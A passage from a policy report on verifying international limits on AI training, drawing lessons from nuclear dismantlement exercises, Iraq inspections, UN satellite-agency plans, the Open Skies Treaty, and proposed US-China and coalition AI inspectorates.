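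Britain and Norway designed the measuring device together so that the host could trust it not to store secret data and inspectors could trust that it wouldn't show a green light regardless of what it measured. They used ordinary commercial parts, and each country built a prototype. The parts came in modules, so inspectors could ask for a replacement and take the original away to examine. If the host supplied ten copies of a module, and inspectors picked one at random to use and dismantled the other nine, a host that had rigged one copy would escape detection only one time in ten. Inspectors could also examine most modules after a measurement, but not the one that had processed the secret data.

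By 2012 the device could measure real plutonium. Weapons-grade plutonium contains a high share of one form of the metal, plutonium-239, but a government may want to keep the exact mixture in its warheads secret. The device therefore tests only whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above an agreed threshold. The team tried it at Dounreay in Scotland with Euratom inspectors present, improved the calculation and tested it again in 2014. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), by Norway and the United Kingdom, still describes it as a research tool that would be hard to use in a real inspection. Even if the device worked perfectly, a lump of weapons-grade plutonium that had never been in a warhead could turn on its green light.

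### Norway's turn to inspect

In December 2010 the Norwegians played the inspectors at a real Atomic Weapons Establishment site, in an area that Britain did not use for dismantlement. They saw no British warheads. They only had to learn their way around a storage building and plan a later inspection, but they left with an incomplete understanding of the building and its purpose.

The hosts gave the Norwegian inspectors no building plans, described the building in ambiguous terms and refused to discuss how the bomb containers were made. The inspectors therefore could not judge whether a seal on a container would work, or identify routes someone might use to remove material. Fire and explosives rules also reduced their time inside and made it harder for them to talk to each other.

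The organisers had told the hosts to put security first and to wait for questions, so the result partly reflects those instructions. It is still probably a better guide to a real inspection than the 2009 success, when inspectors from a nuclear power dealt with cooperative hosts in a mock-up. The Norwegians had to work out what to ask without knowing what normally happens in a weapons complex, a difficulty that Cohen and Levinthal's research would predict.

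Shared expertise did not guarantee confidence either. Britain and the United States held their own exercise in 2010 and 2011, and FAS's *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that the participants' confidence in the process could easily be disrupted.

### Bringing in more countries

Twelve states without nuclear weapons and the United States sent delegates to a British and Norwegian workshop in London in December 2011. From 2013, students from Egypt, Germany, Russia, South Africa, Britain and the United States took part in six exercises in Norway. King's College London used the exercises to study how inspectors gain and lose confidence. It distinguishes confidence, which rests on evidence, from trust, which is a belief about the other side's motives. Norway and the United Kingdom warn that inspectors who get to know their hosts may confuse the two.

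The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV), which includes states with and without nuclear weapons, later worked through a simulated dismantlement. Its *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* concludes that the available ideas for technology and procedures should allow several countries to monitor dismantlement jointly while protecting secrets. This is encouraging, but a walkthrough can't test how staff at a real weapons site would treat visitors.

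*Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent exercise, a three-day workshop where 25 diplomats, military experts and policymakers from every UN region simulated talks on how to verify warheads. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals had expired without a replacement, and the organisers worried that states would have fewer capable negotiators by the time they needed them again.

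### Knowing too little or too much

Inspectors who know too little can fail to recognise what they see. In 1991 an IAEA team visited Tarmiya in Iraq and saw huge magnets attached to spools of copper wire. Project Syndicate's *Inspecting Iraq* says the Iraqi official in charge called them maintenance equipment for power stations. Tarmiya was Iraq's main site for calutrons, machines that use magnets to enrich uranium. FAS's *Deception Activities* says Iraq had hidden the site's electricity supply by running an underground cable from a substation several kilometres away.

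The United States had given up calutrons soon after the Second World War and had long since declassified the details. According to Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, neither the Americans nor the Russians believed that anyone would use such an outdated method. An inspector would have needed to know something about making bomb material to doubt the official's story. Choosing and training inspectors therefore poses a dilemma, because the knowledge that protects them from deception may also help their own government, or a later employer, build what the treaty restricts.

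### Did Iraq learn from inside the IAEA?

Inspectors also know how inspections work, which is useful to a state that wants to cheat. The Middle East Policy Council reports that an Iraqi physicist, Abdul-Wahid Al-Saji, served as an IAEA inspector, and that Iraq gradually came to understand the agency's procedures completely, which helped its weapons programme.

The evidence for this story is weak. The story probably comes from Khidhir Hamza, a senior Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected and gave his account of the programme in *An Insider's Story* (Hamza, 1998). Cole (2003) questioned Hamza's credibility in *No post-1998 Nuclear Weapons Program in Iraq*. Hamza had repeatedly told American television audiences that Iraq was close to a bomb, whereas senior Iraqi scientists said the programme had never restarted after inspectors dismantled it. The Middle East Policy Council's article also contradicts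 itself on a related point. It says Iraq built nothing underground because its officials had learned how well satellites could find such sites, but then quotes the inspector David Kay listing underground facilities among Iraq's methods of deception.

Al-Saji may well have worked for the agency, which recruits from many countries, but he seems unlikely to have inspected Iraq for it. *Testimony from a former safeguards inspector* states that Soviet and Hungarian nationals had carried out all the inspections there since 1976. The Arms Control Association reports that Iraqis believed they could have got around the visits and cameras at the Osiraq reactor, which Israel bombed in 1981. This suggests that Iraq understood safeguards early on, but not that it learned about them from an agency employee.

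Iraq could also learn from being inspected. In the Yale-UN Oral History Project's *Interview with David Kay* (2000), Kay says a typical IAEA inspection was never a surprise, and even after the 1991 war his team at first had to give Iraq at least 24 hours' notice. Charles Duelfer, another former inspector, told the Washington File (2002) that Iraq compiled profiles of the inspectors and followed their travel to understand how they operated. Excluding Iraqis from the agency's staff would not have prevented this. AI inspectors should likewise assume that a violator knows their methods and has tested disguises against them.

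### Why inspection gives away more in some fields

In 1967 West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to spy on their civilian nuclear industry. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb. Nuclear plants are fairly separate from the rest of a country's industry and armed forces, so an inspector in a uranium plant learns little about tanks or aircraft, and this limited the secrets at risk.

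The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to agree on limits to anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so each side would have needed a close look at the other's spacecraft. But by then satellites served ordinary military forces and many industries, and the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections could reveal too much. The talks failed, though bad relations between the two countries probably also contributed.

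Agreements on military AI could have the same problem. Hospitals and armies can use similar chips and software, so inspectors might have to study a system's code to find out what it was for. They could then learn about many other systems that use similar code. Both problems were smaller for warships, which looked different from merchant ships, and the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 did not provide for inspectors.

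A cap on training computation avoids part of the difficulty because it applies whatever the computation is for. Inspectors still have to enter buildings full of secrets, but they do not need to determine whether a model is meant for medical or military use.

### What each checking skill teaches

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, April 2025) covers four risks of joint safety research. Such research could advance the most capable AI everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets about other technology or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. According to the paper, rivals could cooperate more easily on verification and shared protocols than on infrastructure or model evaluation. The paper is about research, but inspecting a data centre would carry many of the same risks.

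Inspectors who count chips learn almost nothing about developing AI models, since they mostly compare serial numbers with a list. They could learn about the building, however, and Bucknall and colleagues warn that they might notice which security systems protect it. The escorts, covers and numbered notepads from the Norwegian exercise would deal with much of this risk.

**Power sensing** is nearly as harmless. Inspectors have to train a model to test a sensor, but a small one like Kimpson's is enough, and the methods for training it are public. The recordings may be more sensitive than the skill, since a detailed one could show a competitor how long each training step takes and how often the chips sit idle. An information barrier could hide the recordings and show inspectors only whether an alarm has gone off. But a bad reference recording can keep the alarm from going off without anyone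 noticing, so someone outside the company should be able to study the raw data, perhaps in a room at the site.

Expertise in **hardware security** reveals little about how to train a model, but it could help someone steal a finished one. A specialist who can judge whether a chip protects its secret key must know how an attacker might extract it. A state with few chips would gain more from a stolen model than from instructions for training one. Bucknall and colleagues add that developing checks inside chips could require deep knowledge of the existing hardware, and that a partner could plant a backdoor and later use it to fake compliance. They suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people who find flaws. Devices that don't depend on the details of the chip would expose less.

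Re-running training code is the check that overlaps most with frontier work. The company's records include the code, data and settings that produced the model, and an engineer who can tell whether a re-run is genuine could probably use them to train a similar model. Bucknall and colleagues expect that developing ways to confirm how much compute a run used would not advance AI. That seems right, but inspectors who applied those methods to a frontier lab's records could learn much more than the amount of compute.

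A trusted computer could do the re-run and report only whether the results matched, like the green light. But if they didn't match, somebody would have to find out whether the company had cheated or small numerical differences had built up, and might need to read the code to do so. The parties should choose that person before the first mismatch.

AI inspections also face a version of the initialization problem, because a company could present a genuine but unimportant training run and hide the one that broke the cap. Unlike the inspectors in Norway, AI inspectors can partly address this by checking whether the declared jobs account for all of the site's computation.

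**Model evaluation**, which tests what a finished model can do, carries the clearest risk of making models better. Evaluators use elicitation techniques to get the best performance out of a model. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks and later became part of the standing instructions for some models. A test of dangerous abilities also gives a developer a score to aim for. Other tests, such as those measuring how often a model produces false statements, are much less sensitive. Inspectors who only check a cap on FLOP don't need to evaluate models.

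### Verification skill as a benefit to offer

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Building Global Capacity* (2014) takes a more favourable view of spreading verification skills. It argues that states without nuclear weapons will be less willing to accept limits on their own nuclear industries if they suspect that the nuclear powers are not disarming, and that taking some part in the checking would reassure them most effectively. Most countries already have many of the skills needed, for example in nuclear medicine and satellite mapping, but few governments have organised them for arms control. The Nuclear Threat Initiative proposes a course for mock inspectors, based on American and Russian experience and open to states with and without nuclear weapons.

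Under an AI treaty, a poor country that registers its few chips and admits inspectors would get little in return, since it has no realistic prospect of breaking the cap itself. As part of the bargain, richer parties could offer to train its customs officers to trace chips and its grid engineers to analyse the power use of data centres. The country could also use these skills against ordinary smuggling and to run its electricity supply, and they would bring it no closer to building a frontier model.

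The case is weaker for hardware attacks, frontier training code and tests of dangerous abilities. A poor state could not do much with a company's training methods without thousands of chips, but its inspector might later work for a rival company or sell the methods to a state that has the chips. Limits on inspectors' later employment would help. AI secrets also probably lose most of their value within a few years, whereas a working bomb design stays dangerous for decades.

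Trainees can learn even the more sensitive work without seeing secrets. Cobalt stood in for plutonium in Norway, and a model whose developers have published its code and data could stand in for a secret one. Trainees could re-run parts of the published model's training and look for segments their instructors had falsified. They would then need practice at a working company site, because the Norwegians' worst problems came from the guards, the safety rules and the hosts' vague answers.

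Not every state needs all these skills. The Nuclear Threat Initiative expects that many would accept the shared judgement of other countries they trust. The parties could therefore limit access to frontier training code to a few inspectors from states with different allegiances, and teach the rest enough to question them.

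## Shared aerial and satellite imagery for states without their own

A satellite can photograph the roof of a weapons laboratory or a data centre without the host's permission, which an inspector would need to go inside. In the 1970s only the United States and the Soviet Union had satellites good enough to check arms agreements, and they rarely shared the pictures. George Ignatieff, a Canadian who presided over the UN Security Council in 1967, complained that during that year's Arab-Israeli war the Council had to follow the fighting in the New York Times while the two superpowers had their own up-to-date information (Dorn, 1987, *Peacekeeping Satellites*).

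### France's plan for a UN satellite agency

In May 1978 the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, proposed an International Satellite Monitoring Agency that any UN member could join. In a memorandum, the French Government (1978) proposed that the agency monitor disarmament agreements and investigate particular disputes. The agency would grow in three stages because satellites were too expensive at the start. The costs below, which Dorn takes from a later UN study, are in 1980 prices.

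| Stage | What the agency would have | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A centre to interpret images from other states' satellites | $8 million to set up and $25–30 million a year to run, plus any charge for images |
| 2 | Ground stations that receive data directly from those satellites | $60–80 million to build ten |
| 3 | Three satellites of its own | About $1 billion |

American prices have risen roughly fourfold since 1980, so the first stage would now cost about $100–120 million a year to run, a little less than the budget of the test-ban organisation in Vienna.

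The UN asked 13 experts to study the plan. They came from countries including France, India, Sweden and Upper Volta (now Burkina Faso), but not from either superpower. Their first report, *Monitoring of disarmament agreements and strengthening of international security* (1979), said the agency would need images with a resolution of 3 to 5 metres to detect large weapons and facilities, and about half a metre to identify most types of weapon. The experts warned that satellites could not check some treaties at all, and that others, such as the NPT, would also need inspectors on the ground. Their full study in 1981 found the agency feasible and lawful, and put the yearly cost of even the most expensive version at well under 1% of world military spending.

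Under the French plan, a government that suspected its neighbour could ask the agency to investigate, but the agency would first need the neighbour's consent. This gave up much of what makes satellites useful, since the superpowers never asked for consent before photographing anyone. France wanted to respect sovereignty, and many states that hoped to see pictures of their neighbours did not want the agency to circulate pictures of their own territory.

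The agency would also have kept the raw images to itself. Dupuy (1984), in *The Structures and the Role of an International Agency for the Control*, explains that most members lacked the skill to interpret them, so sharing them would have favoured the few that had it. Members would instead have received a factual report in plain language, for example on the size of a troop movement. This would have suited a government with no analysts, but a government with two or three analysts could not have had them check the agency's work against the images. The test-ban organisation avoids this problem by sending members both the raw data and its own analysis.

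One legal idea from the UN study could still be useful. Some treaties let each party use its own national technical means, which is little help to a party that has none. Ushioda (1992), in *Satellite-Based Multilateral Arms Control Verification Schemes and International Law*, describes how the founding treaty could have let members treat the agency's satellites as their own. Members could then have used the agency to check some existing treaties without amending them.

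### Why nobody built it

The United States called the agency neither feasible nor desirable. According to Ushioda, it argued that members would struggle to agree on decisions and on access to the data, that the agency might cost as much as the entire UN, and that the space powers would not hand over images they needed for their own checks. It also said that interpreting images required experience, as well as information from many other sources, a point the UN's experts partly accepted. The Soviet Union objected to monitoring that was not tied to actual disarmament.

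Most other governments liked the idea. In December 1978 the General Assembly voted 121 to 0 to study it, with both superpowers among the 18 that abstained. In 1982 it voted 126 to 9 to look into practical arrangements. This time the Soviet Union voted against, and the United States abstained again. The following year the Secretary-General replied that the Assembly would have to decide how to create the agency, and the Assembly took no further step.

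Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA in 1978 and supported the American position, later called it a mistake. Dorn quotes him as explaining, "We wanted exclusive control over the data we could gather". That seems to explain the American refusal better than the cost or the voting rules do. The plan's first stage depended on images donated by the two governments that had the most to lose by sharing them, and the other members were not prepared to pay for the third stage themselves.

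France went ahead with a smaller group. Dorn (1986) reported in *Peacekeeping Satellites for the United Nations* that it worked with Sweden and Belgium on the SPOT satellite, which had a resolution of 10 metres and whose images anyone could buy. With those images on sale, a centre like the one in the first stage of France's plan could open without the superpowers' help. Western European states founded one in Spain in the early 1990s, and it now belongs to the European Union. Its analysts study images from commercial satellites and from member states' own, so a small EU member has roughly what France once offered to the whole UN.

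### Open Skies

Aircraft offered another way to share imagery. In 1955 US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's reconnaissance planes fly over their territory. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev called this a "bald espionage plot". His suspicion had some basis. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* (1985) points out that the United States then had the weapons to attack Soviet nuclear forces but lacked accurate information about where they were.

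President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989, and NATO and the Warsaw Pact began negotiations in February 1990. Governments from both sides signed the Open Skies Treaty in March 1992, after the Warsaw Pact had dissolved, and it took effect in January 2002. Each member had to accept a quota of flights every year, based largely on its size. The quota was 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, and two for Portugal. No member had the right to make more flights than it had to accept.

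The visitors gave at least 72 hours' notice of their arrival and then proposed a route, which could pass over any part of the country, including military bases. The host could object to the route for reasons of flight safety but not to protect secrets. The host's officers inspected the aircraft and its sensors, then joined the flight to observe. The host could require the visitors to use an aircraft it supplied instead of their own.

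The treaty limited the sensors to a resolution no finer than 30 centimetres for photographs, 50 centimetres for infrared images and 3 metres for radar. This was enough to tell a tank from a lorry. Because of the limits, hosts knew in advance how much a flight could reveal, and members could use equipment available on the open market.

Both sides received the images, and any other member could buy a copy. Portugal could therefore buy a German or American crew's photographs of a Russian airbase at little cost and without using its own quota. States without suitable aircraft could borrow one, join another country's crew or fly in the host's plane. Belgium, Canada, France, Portugal and several others shared a camera pod that fitted under a Hercules transport aircraft. In December 2018, soon after Russia seized three Ukrainian naval vessels, an American plane carried Canadian, French, German,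 Romanian and British observers over Ukraine. NTI's *Treaty on Open Skies* classes this as an extraordinary flight, outside the normal quotas.

American satellites took sharper pictures than these aircraft, but the treaty's images had two advantages for a weak state. They were not secret, so a government could show them to its parliament or an ally, which it often can't do with intelligence. They were also hard to dismiss as forgeries, because officers from the country being photographed had watched the crew take them.

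### The two withdrawals

The United States left the treaty in November 2020, complaining that Russia had broken it. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Russia had limited the length of flights over Kaliningrad, kept aircraft at least 10 kilometres from part of its border with Georgia, and set minimum altitudes over Moscow. The complaints were serious, but these areas make up a tiny part of Russia, and by leaving, the United States gave up its right to fly over the rest.

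The United States could leave the Open Skies Treaty because it had satellites. The Fulcrum notes that European allies, which had nothing comparable, urged it to stay. The rule that let poorer members obtain everyone's images then became a reason for Russia to leave. Russia argued that the remaining members could not guarantee to keep their images of Russia from the United States, and it left on 18 December 2021. Members of an AI agreement who share power readings or chip records would need to settle beforehand what they may pass on to a state that has withdrawn.

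According to SIPRI, the 32 remaining members of the Open Skies Treaty promised to continue it, but they can't fly over Russia or the United States. They can still fly over one another, and they have the aircraft, trained crews and a tested procedure to do so. That may help neighbours with a dispute, such as Greece and Türkiye. It would do little to check a cap on AI training, because the United States has left the treaty and China never joined.

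### Buying pictures instead

Commercial satellites have closed much of the gap in image quality. The best now offer a resolution of about 30 centimetres, the same as an Open Skies camera and better than the UN's experts asked for in 1979. A cooling unit 10 metres long would be one pixel long in an early SPOT image and more than 30 pixels long in a 30-centimetre image. Aircraft can still fly below the clouds, which block a satellite's view unless it carries radar.

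Images are affordable for a state that knows which sites to photograph. At $1,000 an image, within the range given earlier, monthly pictures of 20 data centres would cost $240,000 a year. The highest estimate of the number of data centres above 10 MW worldwide is 1,325, and a group of states could photograph that many every month for about $16 million a year. The group would have to negotiate the right to share the images, because commercial licences often restrict sharing.

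States also need analysts to interpret the pictures. In October 1962 American analysts showed President John F. Kennedy photographs of Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. SIPRI quotes Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy as saying that the experts' conviction persuaded the president, who might have doubted them if he had not already learned to trust them. A minister looking at an ally's photograph of a data centre would be in a weaker position than Kennedy, because the analysts would work for another government. Even two trained analysts whom the minister trusted could make a great difference.

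The greater weakness is that another government can interrupt the supply. In March 2025, in the middle of a war, the United States suspended Ukraine's access to a US government programme that supplied images from the company Maxar. It was pressing Ukraine to negotiate at the time, and it ended its wider pause on intelligence sharing a few days later. Ukraine could still seek images from other suppliers, but it had lost an important source without warning.

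A government can also limit what commercial satellite companies supply. American law allows the government to restrict what licensed operators collect and sell when national security is at stake, and it separately limits the detail in images of Israel. In October 2001, during the war in Afghanistan, the United States instead bought exclusive rights to images of the area from the Ikonos satellite, then the sharpest on the market.

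The United States would have a conflict of interest under an AI agreement, because it is home to major image suppliers and would also have the most data centres to watch. China would have a similar conflict on a smaller scale. A cautious state would sign contracts before any dispute arises, with companies in at least two countries that are unlikely to act together. It could then also compare different suppliers' images of the same site, which would make a doctored image easier to detect.

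### What a small state would learn about an AI site

Suppose that the government in the opening example buys its own photograph of the accused data centre. Its analysts count the cooling units and estimate that the site can support 20 MW of computing, or about 20,000 H100s. For the Memphis site described earlier, estimates made in this way ranged from about two-thirds to five-thirds of the expected capacity. The same error here would mean anything from 13,000 to 33,000 chips. If the share of peak performance might be anywhere from 15% to 40%, 30 days of training would use:

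lowest estimate: 13,000 × 10^15 × 0.15 × 2.6 million ≈ 5 × 10^24 FLOP

highest estimate: 33,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 2.6 million ≈ 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The top of the range is nearly seven times the bottom, and the range includes the cap of 10^25 FLOP. A picture of today's site therefore can't settle the accusation, but it would give the government grounds to reject a claim that the site had used 10^26 FLOP that month.

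Older pictures may be more useful. Satellite companies keep archives, so the government could order an image from the month when the ally says the training took place. If the cooling units had not yet arrived, the accusation, or at least its date, would probably be wrong. If they appeared months before the operator declared the site, the government would have evidence it could show to anyone that the declaration was late.

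Neither the ally's photograph nor the government's own could show what the chips had been used for, what type they were or who was renting them. An infrared image might show that the equipment was running, but not what it was computing. A satellite that takes one picture as it passes can't record the regular pattern of power use that a meter picks up during training. A company could also split a training run among several sites that would each look ordinary from above.

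To learn more, the state would have to ask for an inspection, and the image could help it decide what to ask for. Its analysts could compare the substation, generators and cooling units in the image with the site plan the operator gave the inspectors. If the image showed containers beside the substation that were not on the plan, they might hold batteries, which could hide a training run from a power meter. The inspectors would then know to open the containers before deciding where to put the meter.

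## Proposals for an international AI inspectorate and for checking between the United States and China

If a satellite image gives a state grounds to ask for an inspection, an AI treaty could have an international body carry it out, as the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties do. Or the United States and China could inspect only each other, much as Washington and Moscow did when they limited their missiles. Either arrangement would affect countries without frontier labs, so they have reason to ask what evidence each would give them.

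### The coalition in the Scher treaty

Scher and colleagues propose a coalition of all the treaty's parties, with two organs. An Executive Council would set policy, adopt the budget and approve challenge inspections, which a party requests when it suspects another of cheating. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work, such as tracking chips and checking what they are used for. The Council would appoint the Technical Body's Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, and could dismiss the Director-General early.

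The Council would start with two members, the United States and China, and could admit others later. Its decisions would require consensus, and each member could veto anything the technical body decided. The draft says this copies the IAEA board that governs nuclear safeguards, but that board has 35 members and none of them has a veto.

The United States and China would also control the inspections of training runs. Before a run large enough to need approval, the developer would have to show the technical body all its code and training data. Inspectors representing the two countries would then have to approve the run in writing, at the site, and either could refuse. For example, if a Brazilian university wanted to train a medium-sized model, an American and a Chinese inspector would have to travel to Brazil to approve it, while Brazil would have no power to approve or refuse a run in Texas.

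National intelligence would keep a large role. The draft lists satellites, intercepted signals and cyber operations among the means parties may use, and it centralises only the functions that Scher and colleagues think must be central. The United States and China would each run their own checks in parallel, and the technical body would help by sending them information about declared training runs.

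Other parties would get less information than the two leading powers. The Council could invite selected states to its debates and show them sensitive information. A later article covers information sharing among the parties, but the articles on institutions and training entitle only the two leading powers to data on declared runs. The test-ban organisation, by contrast, offers its measurements to every member.

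Scher and colleagues argue that the Council's small size reflects where power over AI lies and lets it change the rules faster. In an emergency, the Director-General could change the training limits for 30 days without waiting for a vote. Scher and colleagues expect other states to join because of American and Chinese influence, and because the treaty would deny AI chips to countries outside it unless their computing was too small to matter.

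Taiwan is the hardest case, since it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as a province. The draft suggests an arrangement like the one for Taiwan's nuclear sites. The IAEA inspects those sites under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States, although Taiwan doesn't belong to the NPT. Under such an arrangement, Taiwan would have no vote on the rules even though its factories would be among the most closely watched places in the world.

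### Borrowing from nuclear safeguards

Much of the technical body's work would resemble the IAEA's. Each party would update its register of large clusters at least every 90 days. Each would also give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and the technical body would have to approve the move. Broken chips would stay in the records until inspectors certified their destruction. This would close a loophole like the one in the European case, where an operator had written off nuclear material that still existed.

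Chips are in one way easier to account for than uranium. Inspectors at a fuel factory have to allow for small errors in weighing tonnes of material, whereas they can count chips individually and chips can carry serial numbers, so the records should match the stock exactly. But inspectors learn less from confirming that chips are still in place than from confirming the same of uranium, because someone could use a chip to break the treaty without removing it from its sealed rack.

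*Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, describes a lighter system. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The company supplying the computing power would confirm that the developer had done so before giving the developer access. The brief gives the views of the board's independent scientists, not those of the UN.

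This would give the international body a second source of information without sending anyone to the site. It would work best when the developer rents its chips, because a company that trains models on its own chips, as Google does, would be confirming its own notification. The brief also warns that developers could rent computing power in countries outside the system.

The board lists four ways to verify claims about AI: audits by people, software records that are hard to falsify, checks built into hardware, and protection for whistleblowers. It finds hardware checks attractive where the parties can't agree on a trusted auditor. But experts' estimates for a system that rival states could use range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. A treaty that depended on such hardware from the start would be risky, and the board recommends starting with software records and developers'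 own reports.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but have not agreed to inspect anything. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, China announced an AI dialogue as a formal result of the Beijing summit in May 2026, while the United States at first issued no matching statement. A first discussion took place in September during trade talks in New York. Wallstreetcn (2026), a Chinese financial news site, reports that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led it.

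Later that month President Xi Jinping visited Washington, and the two sides formally established the dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as saying the next exchange would happen "by November 2026" and the Chinese government as saying "in November".

It is unclear whether that round took place. Bessent had said that President Donald Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November would advance the dialogue. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety at the meeting, but it mentions no separate round. On 24 November, the Chinese magazine Caixin still said only that the next dialogue was set for November.

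The warning channel is also vague. Nobody has said which incidents would justify using it (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Public statements don't explain who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). One suggested answer, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, is a coordinating group with subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists, who would review incidents together afterwards.

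The only substantive promise from Shenzhen would be very hard to check. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved. An outsider could hardly tell whether an officer had weighed a decision or merely approved a computer's recommendation. A training cap would be easier to verify, but the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump also told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI. That opposition makes an international inspectorate unlikely for now.

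### Three approaches for two rivals

Researchers have gone further than the governments. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, 12 Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) explore how the two countries could check shared commitments on AI safety. They want negotiators to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. For example, negotiators could replace "We will develop AI responsibly", which is too vague, with "this site trained no model above the cap in March".

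Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches to verification, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. The methods described earlier fit these categories fairly well: interviews and site visits are forms of oversight, cryptographic proofs such as FlashProve's are proof-based, and power meters, network taps and chip-signed reports are part of the infrastructure. They caution that some mechanisms are more mature than others, and that finding acceptable ones will take more research, testing and consultation with governments and industry.

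The approaches also differ in how much other countries could learn from them. Oversight mainly informs the inspectors who are present. If an American inspector is satisfied with a Chinese data centre, Kenya learns only that. A proof is easier to share, because Kenya could run the checking program on its own computer, though a sample of real replies might contain customers' private messages. A meter's readings are just as easy to copy, but Kenya would have to trust whoever built and installed the meter. The United States and China could therefore choose methods that let other countries check some of the results.

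### One tip, followed through both arrangements

Suppose an engineer at an American data centre tells the Kenyan embassy that the site was used throughout October to train a model above the cap, although it was declared for inference only.

If Kenya belongs to the coalition, it can take the tip to the technical body. Analysts there compare the tip with the site's entry in the register and with any monitoring records. Kenya then asks for a challenge inspection, which the Council must approve. China would probably agree, but if the decision requires consensus, the United States could block an inspection of its own site. The Chemical Weapons Convention is much less favourable to the accused, because a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its Executive Council vote to stop it.

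If inspectors go in, they may find the chips serving customers, as the operator declared. They have to rely on logs, stored power readings and interviews. Kenya may receive only their conclusion, unless the Council invites it to see more. It can still ask whether the inspectors examined the dates the engineer gave, and the draft includes a process for resolving disputes.

Under an agreement between only the United States and China, Kenya has no procedure to use. It can give the tip to China, which may ask to visit the site, request proofs of the declared work and read the power meter. If China finds a breach, it may protest publicly or keep quiet in return for something it wants, such as easier access to American chips. If China finds nothing, Kenya may never learn that China investigated.

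| | Scher coalition | Agreement between the two powers |
|---|---|---|
| Who can ask for an inspection | Any party, subject to the Council's approval | The United States or China |
| Who sees the raw evidence | The technical body, the two powers and any states they invite | The two powers |
| What Kenya receives | A conclusion, and more if invited | Whatever either government releases |
| What Kenya can dispute | The conclusion, through the treaty's process | Nothing, except in public |

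The two columns differ less than the word "coalition" implies. Kenya gains a place to take its evidence and a staff required to keep records, but in both columns it depends on Washington and Beijing for access to anything sensitive. For other states, who sits on the Council may matter more than whether an international body exists.

### Finding the staff

An AI secretariat would have to compete with frontier labs for staff. Most international organisations follow the UN's pay scale, which is benchmarked against US civil service pay, and the labs pay far more. Matching the labs would be expensive relative to an organisation's budget, but cheap for its member states. At an assumed $1 million a year each, 50 engineers would cost $50 million a year, which is more than a third of the test-ban organisation's budget but would buy only about 1,600 H100 chips.

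The number of inspectors needed depends on the rules. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running for about a week could reach the size at which a run needs approval. If one in a thousand of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents were used only for runs of this minimum size, inspectors would have to approve about 1,250 runs a week. Even if each inspector reviewed five a week, which would be fast, the United States and China would each need about 250 inspectors for this task alone. The draft lets the technical body exempt activities it considers safe, such as medical research, and the body would probably have to do so often.

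Most of the staff, such as the technicians who count chips, would not need to have worked at a frontier lab. The shortage would be of people who can tell whether a company's training records are genuine. Even research on verification has few specialists. Four of the 15 experts at the UN board's roundtable (Baker, Harack, Scher and Trager) had also worked on prominent verification proposals. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of outside opinion than the number of publications suggests.

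A secretariat could borrow engineers from companies or governments for a few months at a time, as ABACC does from the nuclear industry. This would keep the inspectors' knowledge current, but borrowed experts may also work for their own governments, which is the problem that ruined UNSCOM's reputation. Permanent staff pose less of this risk, but their knowledge goes out of date sooner. A mixture seems best, in which borrowed engineers never inspect a competitor of their employer and permanent staff decide what goes into the report.

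Automation would reduce auditors' work, particularly in reading logs, and the UN board points out that checks built into hardware would reduce it too. But the most capable AI models come from the companies under inspection, and a secretariat that fed evidence into one would have to trust the company that made it. The secretariat could instead run a model with published weights on its own machines, and test whether the model finds breaches that staff have planted in records.

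### Money and chips without a master

The Scher draft makes members of the Executive Council pay the regular budget. At first, the United States and China would pay for everything, and either could severely weaken the technical body by withholding its share. The two countries pay about 42% under the UN's current scale of contributions. If the agreement used that scale and both stopped paying, the other members could keep a smaller organisation running. A reserve covering a year's costs would give them time to adjust.

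The secretariat would also need its own computing equipment to repeat parts of training runs. In the earlier example, re-running 300 of 10,000 segments took 3% of the original compute. Keeping up with a site of 20,000 H100s would therefore take about 600 chips, costing roughly $19 million. If the operator divided the same work into 100,000 segments, re-running 300 of them would catch the same proportion of falsified work with only 60 chips, but the operator would have to save many more snapshots of the model.

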